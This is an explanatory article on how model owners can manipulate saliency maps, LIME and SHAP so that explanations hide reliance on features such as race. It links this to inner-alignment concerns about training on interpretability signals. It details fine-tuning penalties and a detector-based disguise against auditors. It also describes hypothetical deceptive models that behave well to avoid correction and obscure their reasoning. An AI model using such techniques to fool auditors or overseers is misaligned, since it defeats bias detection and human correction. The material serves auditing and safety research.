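# Manipulated model explanations and what they show about training on interpretability signals

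## What are post-hoc explanations, and why would anyone train a model on them?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained machine-learning model's prediction that a separate method produces afterwards. People want them because a modern model can have millions of numerical parameters, which nobody can read as a set of rules, and because good test results do not show what the model relies on. Experts in medicine, law and finance have used post-hoc explanations to look for errors and hidden discrimination in models they could not otherwise examine.

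Researchers have shown that a model's owner can tamper with its explanations. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, retrained image classifiers until their heatmaps changed, with little loss of accuracy. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, wrapped a classifier that bases its decisions on race so that two popular explanation methods gave innocuous explanations of it. Both are examples of model manipulation, which means changing a model's parameters or structure so that its explanations change while its predictions on real data stay nearly the same.

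That is a problem for auditors. It may also be a problem for developers who train a model on the output of an interpretability tool (a method for finding out how a model arrives at its outputs) in the hope of changing how the model reasons. If a network's explanations can change while its reasoning stays the same, this training may change only the explanations.

### Classifiers and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input $x$, a list of numbers such as pixel brightnesses or the fields of a loan form, and returns a score $z_c(x)$ for each possible class $c$. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training uses a loss, a number that is large when the model is wrong. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class, which is about 0.05 if that probability was 95% and about 3 if it was 5%.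 The training algorithm repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, which is how fast the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

With the parameters held fixed, the same calculus gives the gradient of $z_c$ with respect to the input $x$. This gradient measures how quickly the class score would change with a small change in each pixel or form field. Several explanation methods start from it.

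### Five ways to explain one prediction

The methods relevant here are all feature attributions, which score each input feature for its contribution to a single prediction. When the features are parts of an image, the scores form a heatmap called a saliency map.

The simple gradient map displays the input gradient directly. For a toy score $z = 3x_1 - x_2^2$ at the input $(1, 2)$, the gradient is $(3, -4)$, so a slight increase in $x_1$ raises the score and a slight increase in $x_2$ lowers it somewhat faster. The map can mislead because it covers only slight changes. If a score rises with a feature up to a ceiling, and the input is already far past the point where the score levels off, the gradient for that feature is zero even though the feature is the reason the score is high.

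Grad-CAM applies mainly to convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image and produce one grid per filter showing where its pattern occurs. The method usually takes the grids from the last convolutional layer, weights each one by the average gradient of the class score with respect to its cells, adds them up and sets negative totals to zero. For the class "elephant", for example, a trunk filter might have the value 4 in the top left cell and a weight of 0.5, while a wheel filter has the value 3 in the bottom right cell and a weight of −1. The sum is 2 at the top left and −3 at the bottom right, so the map highlights only the trunk. Since the last layer's grids have few cells, the map is much coarser than a pixel-by-pixel one.

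Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the class score back through the network one layer at a time, splitting each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed. If the class score is 10 and two hidden units contributed 8 and 2, they receive 8 and 2. If two pixels contributed 3 and 1 to the first hidden unit's input, they receive 6 and 2 of its 8. A negative share marks a pixel as evidence against the class.

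LIME and SHAP need no access to the model's interior. They are perturbation-based explainers: they alter the input many times and infer each feature's importance from how the output changes. Slack and colleagues write the two methods as one optimisation problem. Given a classifier $f$ and an input $x$, find the simple model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{x'} [f(x') - g(x')]^2\,\pi_x(x') + \Omega(g),$$

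where the $x'$ are altered copies of $x$, $\pi_x$ gives copies near $x$ more weight, and $\Omega$ is a penalty on complexity. The simple model is linear, and its weights are the explanation.

LIME's designers chose $\pi_x$ and $\Omega$ by rule of thumb. They based $\pi_x$ on an ordinary distance measure and made $\Omega$ the number of non-zero weights. To explain a rejected loan application, LIME would add random noise to the applicant's income, debt and age, record the classifier's output for each altered version, and fit a weighted linear model to those outputs. If the fitted approval score drops steeply with debt and barely changes with age, the explanation lists debt as important and age as unimportant.

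SHAP takes its weighting from game theory, where Shapley values divide a joint payoff among players according to what each adds. Let $v(S)$ be the model's average output when only the features in the set $S$ keep their true values and background data fill in the rest. With $M$ features in all, feature $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

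its average added value over every order in which the features could arrive. Say the approval probability is 0.2 with neither feature known, 0.5 with income alone, 0.3 with debt alone and 0.9 with both. Income adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so it receives 0.45. Debt adds 0.1 or 0.4 and receives 0.25. The two shares add up to 0.7, exactly the distance from 0.2 to 0.9. With many features there are too many sets to check, and the common version, Kernel SHAP, estimates the shares by solving the regression above on a sample.

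### Plausible, stable, faithful

People praise explanations for three different properties that are easy to confuse. An explanation is plausible if it looks right to a person who knows the subject. It is stable if it changes little when something irrelevant changes. It is faithful to the degree that it describes what drives the model's output.

An explanation can look right to an expert without being faithful to the model. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin-cancer network that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn marks around the lesions they judged cancerous. A heatmap centred on the lesion would look excellent to a dermatologist but would be wrong about that network, while a faithful heatmap would highlight the ink and look like a malfunction.

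Stability does not guarantee faithfulness either. A method that highlighted the same spot in the middle of every photograph would be perfectly stable but useless as an explanation. Heo and colleagues cite tests in which other researchers scrambled a network's parameters or its training labels, and the maps from some popular saliency methods changed so little that they seemed to depend very little on the model or the data.

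Heo and colleagues also distinguish stability under changes to the input, which earlier work had studied, from stability under changes to the model, which they study. If retraining changes how a network reaches its answers, a faithful explanation should change too, and unchanged accuracy does not show whether retraining has done so. A map that changes after retraining is therefore, on its own, only weak evidence of unfaithfulness. Slack and colleagues avoid this problem by building a classifier that uses only the sensitive feature on real data, so they know the right explanation before they run LIME or SHAP, whereas for an ordinary network the right explanation is unknown.

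### Why outputs cannot separate two models that agree

The case for training on explanations begins with a limit of ordinary training. The loss on a training set of $n$ examples is

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\bigl(f(x_i), y_i\bigr),$$

where $y_i$ is the correct answer for example $i$. The model enters this formula only through its outputs $f(x_i)$. If two models give the same output on every training example, they have the same loss, whatever produced those outputs.

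Suppose a data set has two features that are always equal, $x_1 = x_2$. Model A computes $z = x_1$ and model B computes $z = x_2$. Neither a loss on outputs nor a test set drawn from the same source can distinguish them, but A's gradient map is $(1, 0)$ and B's is $(0, 1)$. A developer who wants the model to ignore $x_1$ can add the term $\lambda\,(\partial z/\partial x_1)^2$ to the loss, where $\lambda$ sets its strength. This adds $\lambda$ to model A's loss and nothing to model B's. Such a term is an explanation penalty, a part of the training loss that depends on the output of an explanation method. It is one kind of interpretability-based training signal, which is any loss or reward computed from an interpretability tool's output about a model's internals or reasoning.

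Ties of this kind are common in practice, and arbitrary details of the training run determine which model results. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the same source. They examined systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed that sets the starting parameters. The resulting models performed equally well on ordinary held-out data but differed on stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe one particular behaviour.

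In the ink network's case, the doctors' marks may have carried information that the rest of the photograph lacked. If so, a model had to use the marks to get the best score on that data. This is worse than a tie, because the wrong model would have had a lower loss than the right one.

If we can find examples where $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ, the ordinary loss will separate the two models, and adding that data is probably a better way to fix model A than looking inside it. D'Amour and colleagues likewise call for explicit tests of required behaviour. The argument for looking inside is strongest when nobody can produce the telling examples in advance. Stephen Casper, an MIT researcher who works on interpretability and adversarial attacks, told Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP that some faults appear only on highly unusual inputs, and that interpretability is one of the few approaches that might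 find them without those inputs.

### Inner alignment and the missing signal

AI safety researchers had encountered the same ambiguity in inner alignment, the problem of making a trained model pursue the goal it was trained for. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with a button that always turns on a lamp after ten seconds, in an environment with no other way to light the lamp. Training rewards the light. A system that seeks light and a system that seeks button presses both press the button as often as they can, so selecting on behaviour cannot distinguish them. The reward arrives with the light and not with the press, which is a clue to the intended goal, but both systems collect that reward equally.

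Their paper considers "internals-based selection" as a possible solution, which means choosing among models partly by a function of their inner workings. Ordinary training already does this crudely when it penalises large parameters. The paper judged that the transparency methods of the time were not good enough for anything more refined, and warned that the training process might have to be better at finding problems than the model is at hiding them.

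Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, worked the idea into a training scheme. His hardest case is a model that behaves well in training just to avoid correction, then misbehaves once it sees a signal that no trainer can fake. One such signal, an example he takes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, is the factorisation of RSA-2048, a published number that nobody had managed to factor. An adversary can't put that factorisation into the training set, so it only has to describe a situation. An overseer, typically a person working with the model's help, then estimates how likely the situation is in deployment and how likely the model is to behave unacceptably in it. The product of the two estimates becomes a penalty. The overseer can make the second estimate only by understanding the model's internals, and Hubinger lists "transparency via training",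 which means rewarding the model for being easy to inspect, as one of three ways to gain that understanding.

A later survey, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020), compared occasional inspection with training directly on the inspector's verdict. Occasional inspection might come too late, after a deceptive model has learned to obscure its reasoning. Training on the verdict could push the model away from deception from the start, but the model could also overfit to the verdict, yielding "obfuscated models that pass oversight".

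Training a model on its explanation may change the explanation without changing the model's reasoning. For example, let $x_1$ be 0 or 1 and mark membership of a protected group. Let the output probability be $\sigma(k(x_1 - 0.5))$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function, and let the training penalty apply to the gradient of that probability with respect to $x_1$. With $k = 1$, the probability rises from 0.38 to 0.62 between the groups, and the gradient at either group is about 0.24. With $k = 20$, the probability rises from almost 0 to almost 1, and the gradient is about 0.0009. The second model discriminates far more, but its gradient is about 250 times smaller. An auditor who looked at the gradient of the raw score $k(x_1 - 0.5)$ would see 20 instead of 1 and catch the problem, unless someone had also trained the model on that gradient.

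A reader raised this objection under the 2019 post, citing Goodhart's law, the rule of thumb that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The respondent agreed that this was one of the main concerns but thought it was manageable, arguing that the signal has to work only until a model becomes deceptive, so the problem is ordinary overfitting by gradient descent rather than a model scheming against the signal. The respondent hoped to aim the signal at some simple condition that rules out deception and is easy to verify.

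Experiments on manipulated explanations bear on that reply, since in them gradient descent changes the explanation without any scheming by the network. Hubinger did not make this connection himself. None of the 43 references in his 2020 overview is a manipulation paper, although both Heo and colleagues and Slack and colleagues had published by then, and his 2019 post names none either. The comparison is imperfect because Heo and colleagues designed their penalty to produce a misleading map, while Hubinger's penalty is also low for a model that is actually safe, so training might find that model first. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Zvi Mowshowitz, two prominent writers on AI risk, have since warned against counting on this in more capable systems.

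## Can a network be retrained to change its saliency maps but keep its accuracy?

Yes, though the network usually loses a point or two of accuracy. Heo and colleagues added one term to the loss and produced networks whose heatmaps highlighted the frame of the photograph or an object of the wrong class. The retraining failed for some pairings of network and explanation method, and there is much less evidence that the networks still reached their predictions the same way than that their maps changed.

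### A loss with a heatmap in it

Training starts from parameters $w_0$ that already classify well. Continuing from such a starting point is known as fine-tuning, and here it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \mathcal{L}_C(w) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_F(w, w_0),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_C$ is the ordinary classification loss, $\mathcal{L}_F$ is a penalty computed from the network's heatmaps, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. There are four versions of the penalty. Write $h_i(w)$ for the heatmap that an explanation method produces for image $i$ and its correct class, and $d$ for the number of cells in it.

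Location fooling pulls every map towards one fixed pattern, a mask $m$ with 1 in the cells along the border and 0 elsewhere:

$$\mathcal{L}_F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{d}\,\lVert h_i(w) - m\rVert_2^2.$$

The border strip is one-seventh as wide as the image, so on a 7-by-7 map the mask is the outer ring of 24 cells. The penalty is low only if the maps highlight the border, whatever the photograph contains.

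Top-k fooling retrains the network to lower the saliency scores of the cells that scored highest in the original network's map. For each image, the penalty is the sum of the absolute scores that the new map gives to the original top $k$% of cells. Scores in the other cells don't affect the penalty.

Center-mass fooling moves the map's centre of gravity, which is the average position of its cells weighted by their heat. On a strip of four cells with heat 0, 1, 3 and 0, the centre is $(2 \cdot 1 + 3 \cdot 3)/4 = 2.75$. The penalty is the negative of the distance between the new and old centres, so it falls as the centre moves away in any direction.

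Heo and colleagues call these three variants passive, because they aim for uninformative maps. Active fooling aims for a false one. They picked two classes, African elephant and fire truck, and built composite images from two photographs of each, arranged two by two in varying positions. The penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_F = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{d}\Bigl(\lVert h_i^{E}(w) - h_i^{T}(w_0)\rVert_2^2 + \lVert h_i^{T}(w) - h_i^{E}(w_0)\rVert_2^2\Bigr),$$

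with $E$ for elephant and $T$ for truck. It is low when the new network's elephant map looks like the old network's truck map, and the reverse. They used 1,100 composites for this term and kept 200 for testing. The classification loss still came from ordinary photographs, and they consider this separation the key to preserving accuracy.

Because the heatmaps depend on gradients, training a network to change them requires differentiating those gradients. Heo and colleagues did this by treating the backward pass that produces the heatmap as part of the normal computation, then running a second backward pass through all of it. The rest of the training was routine, and they ran it on a gaming graphics card.

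### How often the maps changed

The researchers used public versions of VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, three widely used convolutional networks, pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They ran each variant once against Grad-CAM and once against LRP. For LRP, they mostly used maps taken at the network's last convolutional stage, which were easier to manipulate than pixel-level maps. The LRP figures below refer to these coarser maps. The researchers also took simple gradient maps at that stage, but found them too noisy to train on and used them only to check for side effects.

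Their fooling success rate is the share of test images whose map passes a fixed threshold. For the passive variants, they computed it on 10,000 random ImageNet validation photographs not used in training, and for Active fooling, on the 200 spare composites. They set the thresholds by watching the maps change during training and noting the penalty value at which a map looked fooled.

Some of these thresholds are generous. A map passes for Location if its average squared distance from the mask is at most 0.2. If heat values lie between 0 and 1, a map with 0.6 in every border cell and 0.4 everywhere else scores 0.16 and passes, although a viewer would see only a faint frame. For Center-mass, the centre has to move by a tenth of the image's diagonal, or about 32 pixels on an image 224 pixels wide. A NeurIPS reviewer of Heo and colleagues' paper would have preferred a direct comparison of the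 maps before and after, using rank correlation. The test for Active fooling comes closest to that. It counts a map as swapped if its rank correlation with the other class's old map exceeds its correlation with the old map for its own class by at least 0.5.

The table gives the success rate, in per cent, on the method the researchers trained against. The Active rows list elephant first and fire truck second.

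| Variant | Trained on | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Grad-CAM | 89.2 | 97.3 | 81.8 |
| Location | LRP | 87.5 | 83.2 | 26.6 |
| Top-k | Grad-CAM | 96.0 | 99.9 | 98.3 |
| Top-k | LRP | 96.3 | 61.5 | 53.8 |
| Center-mass | Grad-CAM | 81.0 | 67.3 | 72.7 |
| Center-mass | LRP | 99.9 | 63.3 | 51.9 |
| Active | Grad-CAM | 1.0 / 70.0 | 76.0 / 87.5 | 4.0 / 0.0 |
| Active | LRP | 94.5 / 95.0 | 34.0 / 31.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

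Of the 18 passive combinations, 17 fooled more than half of the maps. Before the manipulation, Top-1 accuracy (the share of the 50,000 validation photographs for which a network's first guess was right) was 72.4% for VGG19, 76.1% for ResNet50 and 74.4% for DenseNet121. Top-5 accuracy (the share with the right label among the first five guesses) was between 90.9% and 92.9%. The 24 manipulated networks lost an average of 1.6 points of Top-1 accuracy and 0.8 points of Top-5 accuracy. The largest Top-1 loss was 3.1 points, for ResNet50 with Location fooling on LRP, and the smallest was 0.2 points, for ResNet50 with Active fooling on Grad-CAM.

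Two networks can each classify 73% of photographs correctly but get different ones wrong, so similar accuracy does not guarantee similar answers. Heo and colleagues report accuracy but not how often a manipulated network gave the same answer as the original.

### Where the manipulation failed

Active fooling worked clearly on VGG19 with LRP and on ResNet50 with Grad-CAM, where the elephant map had negative values on the elephants and positive values on the fire trucks. On VGG19 with Grad-CAM, the truck map moved to the elephants in 70% of composites, but the elephant map almost never moved. Active fooling essentially failed on DenseNet121, with success rates between 0% and 4%.

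Heo and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 15 for DenseNet121 and to no more than 6 in any other run, so the failure was not due to a low $\lambda$. They suspect that the network's complexity matters. The parameter counts are consistent with this, at roughly 144 million for VGG19, about 26 million for ResNet50 and about 8 million for DenseNet121, but the three networks differ in so many other ways that this is a guess. They also point out that the threshold may be too strict here, because some DenseNet121 maps did spread from one object to both.

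There are other reasons to be cautious about the Active results. The reviewer who disliked the success rate also doubted that glued-together photographs of a single pair of classes show much about two objects in a natural scene. The swap may have damaged the classes involved, too. Heo and colleagues checked this and concluded that the accuracy loss was spread over all 1,000 classes, but in the most successful case, VGG19 with LRP, accuracy on fire trucks fell from 94% to 78%, or 8 fewer correct photographs out of 50. Figures from so few photographs are noisy (the same manipulation raised ResNet50's fire-truck accuracy from 88% to 94%), so the drop is only a reason for doubt.

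The most useful failed manipulation targeted SmoothGrad, a method that averages the simple gradient maps of many copies of an input, each with random noise added. When Heo and colleagues tried Location fooling on VGG19, the network lost about 10 points of Top-5 accuracy before its SmoothGrad maps looked convincingly fooled. They added this experiment during peer review, and one reviewer thought it very important because it separates a sturdier explanation method from weaker ones.

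Their explanation is that many decision boundaries classify the data about equally well but have different gradients at the data points, and that a method that combines gradients from several points leaves less room for such differences. The argument is exact in one dimension, where the average slope of a curve between two points depends only on its height at those points. Changing that average requires changing the outputs, but the slope at any single point can be almost anything.

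This evidence covers one network and one variant, so it doesn't show that SmoothGrad is safe from manipulation. The researchers also describe the run as Location fooling with the simple gradient map, so it isn't clear that they applied the penalty to the averaged map. An attacker who did that might lose less accuracy.

### Would a second explanation method catch it?

An auditor could keep one explanation method undisclosed and compare its results with those of the method the network's owner reports. Whether this works depends a lot on which method the owner trained against, as Location fooling on ResNet50 illustrates.

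When Heo and colleagues trained a network to fool Grad-CAM, 97.3% of its Grad-CAM maps counted as fooled, but only 0.8% of its LRP maps did. An auditor who checked both would see Grad-CAM highlighting the borders of nearly every photograph and LRP rarely doing so, which should be enough to prompt an investigation. When they trained a network to fool LRP, the training fooled 83.2% of the LRP maps, 81.1% of the simple gradient maps and 42.1% of the Grad-CAM maps. An auditor who compared LRP with the simple gradient would usually find that both gave the same wrong explanation.

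In their passive experiments, training on LRP usually fooled Grad-CAM more often than training on Grad-CAM fooled LRP. Training on LRP fooled Grad-CAM in more than 30% of images in eight of nine cases, while training on Grad-CAM fooled LRP in less than a quarter of images in seven of nine. They suggest that the methods' explanations change together because all the methods use gradients in some form, but they don't explain the asymmetry.

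A Location success rate of 0.8% on LRP means that almost none of the LRP maps ended up on the border, but they may still have changed. The results include no success rates for untouched networks, so some of the maps counted in the 42.1% could have passed the threshold without manipulation. Explanation methods also disagree about untouched networks, so an auditor needs to know how much disagreement is normal before treating it as a sign of tampering.

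In *DiffGradCAM*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) measured how far the maps of many methods moved in any direction. They fine-tuned four ImageNet networks for one epoch (a single pass through the training data) to make their maps highlight the border. They then calculated the mean squared difference, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the maps of 5,000 photographs before and after fine-tuning. On ResNet-50, the difference was 0.232 for Grad-CAM and only 0.068 for EigenCAM, which ignores the class being explained. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer network, it was 0.111 for Grad-CAM and 0.173 for EigenCAM. Which method's maps move more can therefore depend on the network.

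Their paper also identifies a loophole that makes explanations of a single class score easy to manipulate. The formula that turns class scores into probabilities depends only on the differences between the scores. If a network adds the same quantity $q(x)$ to every class score, the probabilities stay the same, but the gradient of each score changes by the gradient of $q$. In principle, a network could have nearly any simple gradient map for a given photograph without changing any prediction. They propose explaining the score of the chosen class minus the average score of the other classes, so that $q$ cancels out. On three of the four networks, these maps moved less than half as far as Grad-CAM's (0.057 on ResNet-50), which suggests that fine-tuning had exploited something like this loophole. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, they moved slightly further than Grad-CAM's.

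Piland and colleagues do not report how accurate the ImageNet networks were after fine-tuning. Their evidence on accuracy comes from a smaller task with seven classes of real and fake iris images. On that task, networks trained towards the border mask scored 0.977 and networks trained towards regions marked by people scored 0.972.

A model's owner can also manipulate several explanation methods at once. In *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues worked with small networks on tables of personal data, such as records used to predict income or credit risk. They penalized the gradient of the classification loss with respect to one sensitive feature, such as gender or race. This loss depends only on the differences between class scores, so a network cannot lower the penalty by adding the same quantity to every score. The feature's measured importance fell under six explanation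 methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients (which averages gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one), on both training and test data. On income data, gender dropped out of the top-ranked features for thousands of people.

The networks in that study had at most five hidden layers of 100 units, so the result may not scale to ImageNet. It is still evidence against treating a second explanation method as a reliable check in general. A second method helps against an owner who trained on one kind of map without considering the others. It helps much less if the owner lowers a quantity that most of the methods share. For example, averaging along a path did not protect integrated gradients, even though averaging over noisy copies of the input had made SmoothGrad harder to fool.

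The auditor might instead try to undo the manipulation. Small random noise on an input can expose some attacks on individual images, so Heo and colleagues added random noise to the parameters of a ResNet50 that they had Location-fooled with LRP. As the noise grew, the network's accuracy declined much as the original network's did, and the maps mostly stayed fooled. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small malicious changes to its input, did not protect a ResNet50 either. Location fooling with Grad-CAM succeeded with little change in its accuracy on clean or attacked photographs. A reviewer asked whether further training on the ordinary loss alone would bring the old maps back. Anyone with the training data could test this with little compute, but the published paper does not include the test.

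### Did the networks still use the same pixels?

The new maps could still be faithful if fine-tuning also changed how the networks make their predictions. Heo and colleagues tested this possibility.

*Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023), a survey of explanation methods, describes the usual way to test a saliency map: rank the locations in an image from most to least relevant according to the map, then, in that order, replace a small square around each location with random values. If the map is accurate, the network's score for the class should fall quickly. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average fall so far, including the zero fall before any replacement. If the score starts at 0.9 and drops to 0.6 after one square and 0.3 after two, the falls are 0, 0.3 and 0.6, and the AOPC after two steps is 0.3. A higher AOPC means that the map's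 ranking better identifies what the network relies on.

Heo and colleagues computed these curves over 10,000 validation photographs for a DenseNet121 before and after Top-k fooling with Grad-CAM. They used three orders of removal, one from the original network's map, one from the manipulated network's map and one random. The two networks had almost identical curves when the order came from the original map. With the manipulated map's order, both curves were much lower, falling even below those for the random order. Heo and colleagues concluded that the manipulated network still relied on similar parts of the image and that its new map was wrong.

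This is decent evidence for the network they tested, but it covers only one of the 24 combinations of network, variant and method. They ran no such test for any Location, Center-mass or Active manipulation, or for any network trained on LRP. The new map's poor result is also less surprising than it sounds, because Top-k fooling lowers the scores of the pixels that the original map ranked highest. If the network still relies on those pixels, the new map will rank important pixels low. The argument therefore depends on the comparison between the two networks under the original order.

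That comparison also has a weakness, because a photograph with squares of random noise is unlike anything in the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much this matters in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant value. A ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs then classified 0.5% of them correctly. ResNet-50s trained from scratch on the altered photographs classified 63.53% correctly, compared with 76.68% for networks trained and tested on intact ones. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore came from the altered images being unlike the training data, not from the lost information.

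The random order in the DenseNet121 test is a partial safeguard, since it also damages the images but did less harm than the original map's order. But two networks that share most of their training could still fail alike on damaged images for reasons unrelated to how they handle normal ones. Piland and colleagues go further and reject such tests for manipulated networks, arguing that they measure a map's response to altered pixels, while the manipulation acts on the network's internal activations.

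Retraining after each removal, as Hooker and colleagues recommend, would not settle the question, which concerns one particular network. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on explaining why a classifier chose one class over another, notes that retraining evaluates a series of new models and so mostly measures whether a method finds useful features in the data set. Retraining scores can also mislead. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) found that simple processing of a finished map, which cannot add information about the network, often improves its score, and traced this to a bias in favour of blurry maps.

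Even a perfect removal test would show only which parts of an image the network uses, not how it uses them. If a network recognised a fire truck by its shape before fine-tuning and by its colour afterwards, covering the truck would reduce its performance equally in both cases. The curves are also averages over 10,000 photographs, so they could hide changes on individual photographs.

Heo and colleagues' motivating example most needs evidence that the model still relies on the same features after its explanation changes, but it has none. They trained a classifier to predict income from census records, and its LRP scores put heavy weight on race and sex. They then fine-tuned it with a version of Location fooling that set those two features' scores to zero. Accuracy was essentially unchanged, and the scores no longer revealed the bias. They imagine a "lazy developer" doing this to get past a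 regulator. A reviewer of the paper asked whether the developer might have fixed the model, since the new explanation looks sensible. Similar accuracy can't rule that out, because other features, such as occupation, may carry enough information to replace race and sex.

For a better check on their own networks, Dimanov and colleagues trained comparison networks with the sensitive feature held constant, so that it could not contribute. Their manipulated networks were clearly more accurate than these, so they must still have been using the feature that all six explanation methods now ranked as unimportant. The manipulation probably worked because, as with the steep logistic curve in the earlier example, a penalty on the slope at 0 and 1 does not prevent a jump between them.

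## How can a classifier that decides by race look fair to LIME and SHAP?

The classifier can decide by race for real people and by something harmless for the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate. They mostly test the classifier on those artificial inputs, so their explanations miss its use of race. Slack and colleagues built classifiers of this kind for three data sets on crime and credit. Their method needs no training on explanations, whereas Heo and colleagues fine-tuned a network to change its heatmaps.

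### Why the explainers invent people

Slack and colleagues imagine a company that wants to use a biased classifier for bail, parole or credit decisions. Customers and regulators can submit any input and see the decision, but they can't look inside the classifier. They run LIME or SHAP on some cases, and if the explanations show that race matters, they will probably refuse to approve the classifier.

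An auditor who wants to know how much age affected a defendant's result would ideally compare him with someone identical in everything but age. Real data sets seldom contain such a person, so LIME and SHAP create one. These made-up records often look nothing like real ones. LIME's random noise can turn a yes-or-no field such as race into 0.3 or 1.8, and SHAP's background values can give a 20-year-old the criminal history of a 50-year-old.

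Slack and colleagues plotted real records and LIME's altered copies on the two axes along which the combined data varied most. Even in two dimensions, the copies had a clearly different distribution from the real records, so a program can easily learn to tell them apart.

### One rule for people, another for the auditor

The composite classifier $e$ uses one of two rules, depending on the input:

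$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real record} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is the biased classifier that the company wants to use, and $\psi$ is a harmless classifier that relies on a decoy feature unrelated to race. A separate detector estimates whether an input is real.

Suppose $f$ labels every African-American defendant high risk, and $\psi$ labels a defendant high risk if the decoy equals 1. Real defendants get their labels from $f$. To explain one of those labels, LIME submits thousands of altered copies of the defendant's record. Nearly all go to $\psi$, so their labels follow the decoy, and the linear model LIME fits to them gives the decoy a large weight and race almost none. For one defendant in the experiments, LIME's explanation of the openly biased classifier gave race a weight of −0.42 and every other feature 0. Its explanation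 of the composite gave race 0 and the decoy 0.42.

That explanation roughly describes how the composite treats the altered copies, but it is false for the defendant, whose race alone determined his label. LIME's calculation contains no error, and repeating it with more copies would give the same result.

*Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (2021) compares the deception of explanation methods to the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars cut emissions only during official tests.

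### How often the disguise worked

The largest data set, COMPAS, holds records of 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida. The news organisation ProPublica collected them to study a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. Communities and Crime describes 1,994 American communities, and German Credit describes 1,000 loan applicants. The biased classifier used only one sensitive feature: race for COMPAS, the share of white residents for Communities and Crime, and gender for German Credit. The decoy was an invented column of values for the first two data sets. For German Credit, it was a real field, the loan rate as a percentage of income.

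Slack and colleagues built one set of composites to mislead LIME and another to mislead SHAP. They used 90% of each data set to build them and the rest to test them. The table gives the results with one decoy, as percentages of held-out cases. SHAP counts as misled when the sensitive feature no longer ranked as the most important.

| | COMPAS | Communities and Crime | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
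| LIME ranked the decoy first | 100 | 100 | 91 |
| SHAP misled | 84 | 100 | 85 |
| Same answer as the biased classifier, composite built against LIME | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Same answer as the biased classifier, composite built against SHAP | 91 | 75 | 80 |

An auditor would still see the sensitive feature if it ranked second instead of first, but LIME ranked it second or third only about as often as any other feature. The feature was less completely hidden from SHAP. In the example that Slack and colleagues show, race became much less important in the explanation but did not disappear.

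SHAP was also harder to fool when $\psi$ used two decoys and predicted 1 if exactly one of them was 1. The sensitive feature then lost first place in only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of Communities and Crime cases. Slack and colleagues attribute this to the rule that SHAP scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. If that difference is 0.5 and race receives 0.2 of it because detection is imperfect, a single decoy receives the other 0.3 and ranks above race, but two decoys receive 0.15 each and rank below it.

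### Did the predictions stay the same?

Slack and colleagues measured how often the composite gave the same answer as the biased classifier. They did not measure accuracy against real outcomes or test income prediction. People often summarise their work by saying that the explanations changed and the predictions did not. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, says that LIME and SHAP were deceived with minimal loss of predictive accuracy, and lists income prediction among the tasks.

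The composites built against LIME agreed with the biased classifier on every held-out case, but those built against SHAP disagreed with it on about 55 of 617 defendants, 50 of 199 communities and 20 of 100 loan applicants.

The changed answers also make the explanations less false. If the harmless rule matches the biased classifier half the time by chance, a disagreement rate of 25% suggests that the detector sent about half of the real communities to the harmless rule. Race played no part in the decisions on those communities, so explanations that leave race out are correct for them, and the system discriminated less than the biased classifier alone would have.

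This loss of agreement is not fixed. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, rebuilt the composites with slightly different SHAP settings. With one decoy, their composites agreed with the biased classifier on 93% of COMPAS records, 97% of communities and 83% of German loan applicants.

### Fooling LIME is not enough to fool SHAP

The composites built against LIME did not work against SHAP, and those built against SHAP had mixed success against LIME. The LIME composites probably failed because their detectors had learned to spot random noise, while SHAP's test records combine ordinary values from different people. An auditor who ran both methods would have caught a company that had prepared only for LIME. Slack and colleagues did not report a composite built against both methods, but their design does not seem to rule one out.

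Changing an explainer's settings helped much less than switching to a different explainer. The composite still fooled LIME when the researchers changed LIME's distance measure or how much weight it gave to nearby copies. It also still fooled SHAP when they used 5 or 15 groups of background data instead of the 10 that the composite's builders had assumed.

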